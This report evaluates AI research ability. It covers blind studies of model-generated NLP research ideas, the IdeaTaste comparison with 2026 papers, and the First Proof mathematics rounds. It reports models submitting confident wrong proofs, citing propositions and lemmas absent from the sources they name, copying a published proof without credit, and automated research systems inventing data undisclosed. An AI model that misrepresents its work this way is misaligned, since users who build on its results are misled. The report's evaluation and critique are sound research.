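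## Research ideas rated before and after they were tried

Craig's paper pursues a single idea, and physicists may need years to learn whether it was a good one. In natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, a researcher can often test an idea in a few weeks. A group can therefore collect ideas from people and a model, have researchers carry them out, and see whether the ideas that looked best worked best. Researchers at Stanford did this in two stages, two years before the current models.

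Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 NLP researchers $300 each to write up one idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. Every idea had to concern prompting, or how to instruct a language model better. For each expert's idea, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated another on the same topic. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their source, and in a small trial experts guessed the source correctly only half the time. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews of the ideas.

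The reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. That difference held up in three statistical analyses, and it prompted much of the talk about models having better ideas than researchers. But the overall scores were almost the same, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the experts'. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, though this could easily be chance.

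The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought up their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model's proposals were also nearly a third longer, and people tend to trust longer answers more, as Steyvers and colleagues found with quiz questions.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues repeatedly split them into two halves, had one half pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66% for finished papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings of an idea's excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their ratings of its feasibility (0.10).

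### Forty-three ideas carried out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to turn the ideas into finished projects. Each could choose a topic but received a random idea on it, without knowing its source. They had three months and could change details of the experiment, such as the data set, but not the proposed method. Forty-three people finished, 24 with an idea from the model and 19 with one from an expert. Another 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. Those who finished spent 103 hours on average and handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews.

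| Average score (1–10) | Model's ideas, before → after | Experts' ideas, before → after | Difference between the changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

On every measure, the model's ideas were rated higher than the other group's before anyone had tried them and lower afterwards. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 meant that a major conference should reject the paper.

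The researchers seem to have treated the model's ideas with care. Reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original proposals, and the code equally good. They did spend less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours against 113, which may have hurt those projects a little.

### Why the drop is clearer than the final difference

The p-values in the table give the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. All four are small. But when Si and colleagues compared only the final scores, idea by idea, none of the differences was significant, and the p-value for effectiveness was 0.27. This seems odd because both comparisons use the same 43 projects.

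Subtracting each idea's early score from its late score made the data noisier. Their explanation, that ideas vary a lot in quality and the subtraction removes this variation, therefore can't be the main reason. If early and late scores both have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the change has variance 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² only when r is above 0.5. For effectiveness, r was 0.17 among the model's ideas and 0.02 among the experts'.

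Comparing the changes in score instead of the final scores increases the effect more than it increases the noise. On effectiveness, the model's ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind, so the difference between the changes is 1.83 points. That is nearly three times the final difference, while the noise is only about 1.4 times as great. With 43 projects, this is enough to turn an unclear result into a clear one.

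The significant finding is therefore mainly about the reviewers, who had overrated the model's ideas compared with the experts' ideas. Whether the experts' ideas were better is still unclear. The final differences, except for novelty, are significant if all 181 reviews count as separate data points. But four or five reviews of the same paper provide much more information about that paper than about the model's ideas in general, so the comparison by idea is the right one.

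Luck may account for part of the drop. In the full 2024 study, expected effectiveness averaged about 5.5 for the model's ideas and 5.1 for the experts'. Among the ideas that people carried out, the averages were 6.0 and 4.8. If the first reviewers happened to be too generous to these particular model ideas, new reviewers would have scored them lower whatever the experiments showed, an effect called regression to the mean. But even if luck explains the whole discrepancy and the full-study averages are used as the starting point, the model's ideas lost about one point more than the experts', which is much less than 1.83 but still sizeable.

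For someone deciding which idea to work on, the low correlations matter more than the averages. Overall scores from before and after the ideas were tried had a correlation of −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the experts'. With so few projects, even a true correlation of 0.3 could have gone undetected, but the study found no evidence that experts could tell from a proposal which ideas would work, whether a model or an expert had written it. In the acceptance formula, a/b may therefore be close to 1 for ideas on paper, in which case an expert's approval adds almost no information about whether an idea will work.

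The way the harness chose its ideas probably made the drop worse. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Claude ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and about seven of the highest-ranked ideas per topic went into the study. If appeal follows a bell curve, the top seven of 200 average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in appeal. But if the correlation between appeal and quality is only 0.1, they average only about 0.2 above the mean in quality. Choosing from more ideas makes the winner more appealing and more likely to disappoint. The same thing happens when someone asks a chatbot for fifty ideas and keeps the most exciting one.

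### What the reviewers had overlooked

Si and colleagues also compared reviewers' comments from before and after the ideas were tried. In 2024 many reviewers had assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea for reducing social bias would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, almost every reviewer discussed them. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which hardly anyone had mentioned before.

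Some of the model's plans were impractical. One relied on a data set that does not exist. Another proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The person who carried it out used a model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that no humans had checked the answers. The people carrying out the ideas replaced human raters with a model in six of the model's ideas and none of the experts'. This explains little of the drop in ratings, because leaving out all six ideas hardly changes the figures.

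Differential Confidence Mapping, one of the model's ideas, was a more typical disappointment. Language models are often too confident in their wrong answers. The proposal was to ask a model which of two similar questions it was more confident about, combine many such comparisons into a map, and use the map to correct its stated confidence on new questions. Reviewers gave it 6.0 for novelty, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

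The researcher who received this idea built and tested it on several sets of questions. At its best setting, the new method left an average gap of 0.006 between the model's confidence and its accuracy, compared with 0.004 for a simple standard correction. The new method was better at identifying questions that the model should decline to answer, but a small change to one setting removed its lead over another standard method. The new reviewers gave it 6.3 for novelty and 2.3 for effectiveness. The early reviewers were right that the idea was new, but the map took a lot of work for very little gain, which would have been hard to foresee from the proposal.

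The researchers in the follow-up were not allowed to change a method that failed, although people usually do so when working on their own ideas. A model's idea might do better as a starting point for someone free to alter it. But the experts' ideas faced the same restriction, and their average effectiveness score hardly changed.

### Ideas that were already in the literature

Novelty is also hard to judge, because a reviewer may not know the earlier work. The 2024 reviewers looked for earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers, but nobody had asked them to consider whether an idea was copied.

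In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by models and told them to presume plagiarism and search for the source. Gupta and Pruthi verified the experts' claims of reused work in 24% of the documents. Including claims they could not verify, the figure was 36%. One of the documents was an idea showcased in Si and colleagues' 2024 paper, and the reviewers who rated it there had not noticed the overlap with existing work. ACL, a leading NLP conference, lists the study as a winner of its Outstanding Paper award.

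The documents reworded existing methods without crediting the source, so software that looks for copied sentences would probably miss the reuse. A user would also miss it unless they already knew the original paper. The omission may not be deliberate, since the model can reproduce a method from its training data without any record of where the method came from.

The instruction to presume plagiarism probably raised the number of accusations, and experts given the same instruction would surely find some overlap in human proposals too. The verified 24% is therefore a better figure than the 36%. Both figures come from models that are long out of date. But the comparison with the 2024 reviews is worrying whatever the exact rate, because it suggests that ordinary blind review does not establish that an idea is new.

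### Model proposals and the papers of 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and models have improved a lot since. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of model ideas, *IdeaTaste*. They gave each AI agent a large collection of papers from one of four areas of computer science, published up to the end of 2025, and asked it for a research proposal. They then compared the more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

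The comparison works on summaries. A model reduces each proposal and each paper to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model decides, part by part, whether any of them agrees with the paper. Some parts agree far more easily than others, so each part i gets a weight

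w_i = −log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of 2026 papers that agree on that part with at least one of the five most similar *other* 2026 papers. The score for a paper is the total weight of its matched parts divided by the total weight of all five, and a model's score is the average over all the papers.

The table covers research on making machine learning systems run efficiently, where each agent had an assigned topic. It omits the type of contribution, which has almost no weight because nearly every paper shares its type with another.

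| Part of the idea | 2026 papers matched by other 2026 papers | Weight | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.2 | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.8 | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.8 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 4.6 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The models scored about 2% on average, which is 18% of the human level. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another, so the 18% is not the share of the year's research that the models anticipated. The human level is itself only 10.5% to 13.9%, because researchers rarely have the same idea either.

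The human level is also a demanding standard. An author who published in August 2026 could have read papers from January, while the agents could search nothing later than 2025. Research groups also often publish several related papers in a year, and some of the 2026 authors presumably used models themselves. The larger number of human papers gave them little advantage. When Zhong and colleagues produced as many proposals as there were papers, the proposals' scores rose only slightly.

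### Whether matching measures good ideas

A good idea may be one that nobody in the field had. Zhong and colleagues give an example of this difficulty. Some language models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Loading an expert that is not already in fast memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers trained the model to choose recently used experts more often. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict from the user's question which experts it would need, so that the computer could load them early. The proposal seems a reasonable way to tackle the same problem, but under this measure its approach does not match the paper's.

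The results for individual models cast more doubt on the measure, because they show that a high matching score is not a sign of good ideas. Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, had matched the most human ideas, but it got by far the worst ratings, 22.5 out of 100 overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched very few and got the best rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the human papers. Perhaps Llama's proposals were vague, and vague proposals are easier to match.

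The judging model also adds some uncertainty. On 40 test pairs, it agreed with human annotators 87.5% of the time about whether the approaches matched. But Zhong and colleagues had chosen those pairs so that about half were matches. Matches on approach are so rare among the actual proposals that even a few false ones would change the scores a lot.

Zhong and colleagues accept in an appendix that a low matching score does not by itself mean low quality. They still conclude in the main text, based on the blind ratings, that the models lack research taste.

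| Average rating (0–100) | 2026 papers | All models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The widest gap is in expected success, which fits the earlier finding that model ideas look better than they turn out. But this comparison favours the human papers, because they describe finished projects that people thought worth releasing, while ideas that failed early never became papers. The reviewers also read the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper normally reports that the method worked. Zhong and colleagues describe removing results from the summaries but not from the abstracts. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only untested ideas.

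The reviewers correctly labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, but they also wrongly labelled the human papers as AI-generated in 39%. A reviewer who suspects that AI wrote a paper or proposal may give it a lower score.

Zhong and colleagues argue that proposals with no counterpart among the 2026 papers are weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. Reviewers gave those proposals 46.6 for expected success and the matching ones 54.2, which is a small difference with 48 proposals in each group. In the Stanford follow-up, such expectations had almost no connection with the results. Someone would have to carry out a sample of the unmatched proposals to find out whether the field had missed anything.

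The study also provides little evidence about the best current systems. Several of the six models are small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none is a flagship like Claude Fable 5.2. However, reviewers rated proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another budget model, above the human papers for soundness and contribution. Although this result is based on only 16 proposals, it makes it quite likely that stronger models would do at least as well.

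### Many proposals, few different ideas

The lack of variety that Si and colleagues noticed in 2024 persists. In every area, at least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were for a new method, whereas researchers also measure existing systems, build data sets and occasionally prove theorems. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared the overall range of model ideas with that of published papers and, according to Zhong and colleagues' summary, found that the models' range is narrower.

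More specific instructions make a model's ideas much more varied. IdeaTaste includes a diversity score, which is high when a model's proposals have little in common. In one of the four areas, Gemini scored 19% when the agents were given only the area's name and definition, and 53% when each had its own topic. The 2026 papers scored 84%. So a user who wants ten different ideas will probably do better asking ten narrow questions than asking for ten ideas at once.

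Zhong and colleagues found little copying when they compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research with the older papers the agents could search. At most 0.5% of the proposals had the same approach as an earlier paper, compared with 3.4% of the human papers from 2026, though the human figure is partly due to groups continuing their own work. The check compared short automatic summaries, so it could have missed the kind of reuse that Gupta and Pruthi's experts found by deliberately looking for it. Still, it provided no evidence that one in four proposals restates an old method in new words.

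### Model ideas that worked

Si and colleagues mention two systems from 2025, Robin and Google's AI co-scientist, that proposed treatment targets and new uses for existing drugs. Their developers confirmed ideas from both systems in laboratory experiments. These results show that a model can produce a useful idea in biology, but they are weak evidence of how often it does because, as Si and colleagues point out, such projects had tested only one or two ideas each.

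Low odds of success matter much less when a computer can test the ideas. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, the computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Nobody has to judge whether a proposal looks promising. The system found faster ways to multiply matrices. If only one idea in 100 works, testing 500 automatically gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that does. At 100 hours per idea, a researcher would need about 25 years to test that many.

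Most evidence still consists of people's preferences. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a model trained to write research plans that satisfy checklists drawn from existing papers. Experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. The plans may well be better, since a checklist can catch a missing comparison or an unsuitable measure, which reviewers overlooked in 2024. But the model has also learned what a good plan looks like, so the experts' preference doesn't show that its plans would work.

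Language models are not yet reliable at choosing among research ideas. In 2024 the best model judge agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with one another. Zhong and colleagues cite newer work in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty, rated unsound ideas as sound, and did worse than experts at comparing proposals for AI safety research. Agreement with experts may also be the wrong goal if experts cannot tell which ideas will work. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of experiments, which would reward them for correct predictions rather than for agreeing with experts.

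They also suggest having agents carry out the ideas, though in 2025 they considered agents too unreliable for this. METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for agents on tasks with checkable answers, so a 100-hour NLP project no longer seems far beyond them. A repeat of the follow-up with several hundred ideas would be large enough to show whether a current model's ideas are better or worse than experts' ideas, and whether anyone can pick the good ones in advance. People would still have to audit the projects, since Luo and colleagues found automated research systems inventing data without disclosing it.

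## First Proof: mathematicians grade proofs blind

A specialist who reads a proof closely enough can usually tell whether it is right, whereas nobody knows whether a research idea is good until someone has carried it out. The mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams rely on specialists' judgement in First Proof, a series of tests of how well AI systems do research mathematics. Each round has ten problems that arose in the contributors' own work. The contributors have solved each problem with a fairly short proof but not published it, so a model can't look it up.

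First Proof held three rounds in 2026, in February, June and October. The problems, rules and models changed each time, so a higher score in a later round may not be entirely due to better models.

### February: ten confident proofs

The organisers published the first ten problems on 5 February and revealed the solutions about a week later. In the meantime, they tried the problems on publicly available models, including ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models could produce a confident proof of every problem, but only two were correct, so readers could not have used the tone to tell which proofs were right.

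Both successes drew on problems with closely related work in the literature. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed. Two models solved problem 10, which came from the applied mathematician Tamara Kolda, with a technique that was not in her own solution, and neither gave a source. Kolda writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that she suspected a known result only because the two answers were so alike, and that she then had to find the source herself. A user with only one of the answers would not have had that clue. Earlier work did not guarantee success, since an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof of problem 1 and the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

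OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and posted ten attempted proofs on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave the number as at least five, with several others still under review. The organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had convinced the company that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. At least one of the six proofs OpenAI had thought likely to be correct was therefore a false acceptance, even though the company had staff mathematicians and outside experts to consult.

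The five also don't show what the model could do alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts by hand. If each attempt had a 30% chance of being right, for example, at least one of four independent attempts would be right 76% of the time, but only someone who could recognise the right one would benefit. OpenAI disclosed all this and acknowledged that the process fell short of a controlled evaluation.

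### The June rules

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help once a system had started. They admitted only public models and harnesses built on them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and summarises the referees' reports on every solution.

The contributors first had several strong models, including GPT-5.5 at high settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, try each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes. No model solved any of the ten problems used in the test. The June scores would presumably have been higher without this screening.

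About 30 specialists met for two days at Harvard to grade 39 solutions produced by four systems. The editors replaced each system's name with an animal's, such as Ocelot or Badger, and assigned each solution to two or three referees. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection, and the first two counted as a pass. If a proof had an error or gap, the revisions were minor if the referees would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and wouldn't need to check the fix themselves. A correct proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations alone.

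| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, no harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus may be better than its score, because its developers found signs that a timing fault had corrupted the runs.

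Accounts of the June scores differ. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives ProofCouncil six out of ten, the number of its proofs that referees passed. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best model "six or seven". In October the organisers announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine, two more than in the previous round, which implies an earlier score of seven. The discrepancy most likely comes from problem 6, for which ProofCouncil submitted nothing because OpenAI's servers returned repeated errors. Both other systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro solved that problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil plausibly would have too. Castelvecchi also places UCLA ahead of OpenAI, but the editors' verdicts give them the same number of passes, and OpenAI had one more proof rated essentially flawless.

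The referees knew that they were reading AI solutions, so the animal names prevented favouritism between systems but not a general prejudice against AI. Including a few human proofs would have tested for that prejudice. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the referees' individual recommendations, and they disagreed about whether a solution should pass in only one of 39 cases. Si and colleagues' reviewers of research ideas had agreed only slightly more often than chance. First Proof's referees could ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgements weren't fully independent, but experts clearly grade proofs much more consistently than ideas.

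### Citations in place of the hardest step

The referees repeatedly found solutions that proved the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8, on matroids (an abstract form of linear independence), was readable and covered easy material at length. Its crucial step was one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that did not support the claim.

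For problem 4, Larry Guth of MIT had asked for a proof about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without increasing any area. ChatGPT's solution relied on a theorem that was essentially equivalent to the problem. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed, but a reader who assumed that Guth's papers contain results of this kind might not have checked the citation.

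The error in ChatGPT's proof for problem 5 is much harder to see. The problem is to determine whether a heat equation with constant random noise, and an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero, can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The proof needed a property to hold from every starting state, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only from *almost* every starting state, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. A second long-run distribution could consist entirely of those exceptional states, so the proof did not rule one out. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error.

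Problem 3 shows how a more modest answer can be the better one. Take independent coin flips that each succeed with probability p, and give the flips weights that add up to 1. The contributors asked for which p the total weight of the successes is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. For p between 1/2 and 1, two equal weights are a counterexample, because both flips must succeed, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, three equal weights are a counterexample, because at least two flips must succeed. At p = 0.4, this happens 35.2% of the time, less than the required 40%. The range up to 1/3 is the hard part, and the inequality may always hold there. The contributors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using progress on a conjecture almost 40 years old.

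ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The result for p = 2/k seems to be new, and all three referees recommended a pass. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT attempted a more general proof based on two lemmas, which they attributed to papers that do not contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. One of ChatGPT's lemmas was so strong that even a slightly weaker version would have settled a form of another open conjecture.

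ChatGPT failed on problems 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10, and in all five cases it gave a citation in place of the difficult argument. OpenAI may have encouraged this by asking for "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement and telling the model not to return until it had a complete proof. Anyone who receives such a proof could therefore find the step on which everything depends and, if it rests on a citation, read the cited theorem word for word. This check would have exposed the invented proposition in minutes, but it would have helped less on problem 10, where the cited approach works but needs a lot of further argument.

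### A proof copied without credit

Referees also found bad citations in correct proofs. Problem 2 came from the mathematician Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently solved a famous puzzle about Möbius bands. To make one, you give a strip of paper a half twist and join the ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper, which can't stretch, with a surface of flat triangles that stretch and shrink in prescribed ways, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

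Schwartz had predicted before the test that a system would need either its own proof or enough understanding of the published one to translate it into the new setting. Three systems translated the published proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, using the same terminology and labels (T, B, D and H), but never cited it. UCLA's solution cited two much older works on the subject but not Schwartz's. A referee, presumably Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. ChatGPT's solution cited the paper only as background for the other half of the argument.

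All three passed, although a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately for plagiarism. So a pass in First Proof means that the mathematics is right, not that a journal would publish the paper. The missing credit also misleads users about what the model can do, because it makes skilful adaptations look like new solutions to a problem that took Schwartz about four years, off and on. The adaptations are still impressive, and ProofCouncil's included a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

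The referees flagged missing or wrong references in more than half of the 39 solutions. *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching* (Tang and Zhao, 2026) reports the same complaint from some of the mathematicians interviewed in October, who found AI proofs hard to evaluate when citations and explanations were missing.

### Problems that took people months

Most contributors estimated how long their problem had taken them, or would take a good student. These estimates did not predict which problems the models would solve.

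| Problem | Human effort | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random heat equation | Four to five weeks for a group of three | 1 of 4 |
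| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 |

Williams suggested a better predictor to Castelvecchi. She thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature, in subject or in method. This would explain why problem 2 was within reach, though ProofCouncil's success on problem 5 shows that the systems could also find their own approach. Its proof used a known tool in a new way and established a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

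If a model's success depends more on how close a problem is to the existing literature than on how difficult it is, mathematicians will often be surprised both by what the model solves and by what it fails to solve. In June, most people who saw a model solve a problem that had taken two experts several months would have wrongly trusted it with one that had taken Guth a few days of actual work.

### October: wrong answers cost points

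The third round, in October, was the first to penalize bad proofs. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a problem that a system declined to answer scored 0. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems that took part. ProofCouncil returned with newer models, mainly GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra without a harness. Anthropic provided Siege, a set of proof-writing instructions for Claude Opus 5.5. MerLean, another academic harness, used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

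A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The organisers' results chart marks unsubmitted problems only for Siege, so the other four systems apparently submitted an answer to every problem.

| System | Declined | Submitted | Correct | Not correct | Submissions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
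| Siege | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| MerLean | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

A user would rather get no proof from a model than a wrong one. Four of the systems submitted a proof for every problem, even though an incorrect proof could now lose points. All ten of Humanize's proofs contained major errors. GPT-6 Astra got seven of its ten right, but a user would still have had to find the three bad ones.

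Siege declined half of the problems, yet the answers it submitted were no more reliable than Astra's answers to all ten. The comparison is very rough because Siege submitted only five answers. Other systems solved the five problems it declined, so those problems were not beyond current AI, but nobody knows whether Siege would have got them wrong, because it submitted no proofs to grade. To find out, the organisers could make Siege answer every problem, record which ones it would have declined, and have referees grade all the answers.

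The "not correct" column gives an upper limit on confident errors, because a proof that admits a gap can also get a low score. Of the 22 solutions that did not pass in June, Abouzaid and colleagues describe about five in their summaries as admitting that they were incomplete, including ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4. None of these came from ChatGPT, which gave ten apparently complete proofs, five of which failed.

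The October penalty is also too mild to make a submission trustworthy. Suppose that a right proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and the system thinks its proof has a chance q of being right. Submitting is worthwhile if

q − L(1 − q) > 0, which means q > L/(1 + L).

With L = 1, a system maximizes its expected score by submitting every proof it rates as more likely right than wrong. A mathematician who plans to build on the result would want much better odds. Raising the threshold to 90% would require a 9-point penalty for a wrong proof. A system also has to estimate q well, and the October results suggest that Humanize, at least, could not, or that its developers had not adapted it to the new scoring.

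*Continual Graph Memory* contains some evidence on how well a model judges its own proofs. Its developers built a harness called Ansatz and ran it on the June problems in September, with web access switched off. In one variant, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol both proposed and reviewed the intermediate results, and they rejected only 3 of 831. A separate verifier later re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. It also led the developers to withdraw problem 5, one of the seven that the variant had supposedly solved. The 206 were not a random sample and no person checked the verifier, so the true error rate is unknown. Still, because the system approved 99.6% of its own work, its reviews give it little basis for deciding when to withhold a proof.

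### Citations, costs and the work of checking

GPT-6 Astra cited sources better than its predecessor had in June, but referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of its 10 solutions, compared with 7 of 10 for ProofCouncil. Writing improved less than citation did, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026).

The ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888 to run, or about $210 per correct proof, while Astra alone cost $36, or about $5 per correct proof. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, at an extra cost of more than $900 each. More software does not always help. MerLean also had Astra available but solved three fewer problems than Astra did by itself. Humanize cost about $2,000, and referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. So a researcher who has to use open-weight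 models, for privacy or cost, should not assume that the October scores apply to those models.

All these sums are small compared with the cost of checking. If all 30 referees worked through both days of the June meeting, they spent about a day and a half of specialist time on each solution. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each to produce. An article by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Abouzaid as saying that a main lesson of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Few mathematicians can get three specialists to read every proof a model gives them, so the share of accepted proofs that are correct will normally depend on a much weaker check than First Proof's.

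### Expectations that were too low

In February Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models. His forecast was good, since the organisers' trials found two. The same article opened with the verdict that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians", but the February score was soon out of date as a measure of ability. OpenAI's public model solved five problems in June and seven in October.

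The October problems may have been easier, although their human proofs could run to 12 pages, compared with 8 in June. Three of the October systems, including both leaders, could also search the web. Ansatz's later run on the June problems suggests that much of the rise reflects real progress. Its developers report full solutions to nine of the ten, including all three that no system solved in June, and a partial answer to problem 3. This is weaker evidence than the official scores because the human solutions were already public and another model graded the answers instead of a panel of mathematicians.

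The June screening is the clearest example of how a user could underestimate AI. A mathematician who had tried those ten problems on the same strong models for half an hour each would have seen them fail on all ten, and might reasonably have concluded that AI could not do this kind of work. About a month later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of the problems from a single prompt, and the four systems together solved seven. The successful systems were closely related to the models that had failed, but were allowed far more computation. A user who tries the standard version once would not see the effect of that extra computation.

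The June test did not compare humans and AI on equal terms, although humans outperformed AI according to Castelvecchi's headline. The human solvers were specialists who had picked problems from their own research and taken as long as they needed. Nobody gave ten mathematicians the whole set and 24 hours to solve it. Even within a single field, few people would have solved another specialist's problem in a day, and no one could have covered all ten fields alone.

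Aaron Pixton's judgement in August 2025 that models were unhelpful for finding proofs therefore looks outdated, but the warning that their proofs are hard to check fits the referees' experience well. On problem 6, a referee found ChatGPT's rival solution from UCLA technically correct but "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

### Work outside the test

First Proof tests the part of mathematical research that remains after someone has chosen the question, defined the concepts and established that an answer with a short proof exists. Four of the June problems also gave the statement to prove. In ordinary research, a mathematician may spend months on a statement that is false, or true but too hard to prove. The contributors of problem 7 spent two or three hours trying to prove a result before looking for a counterexample, which they then found immediately.

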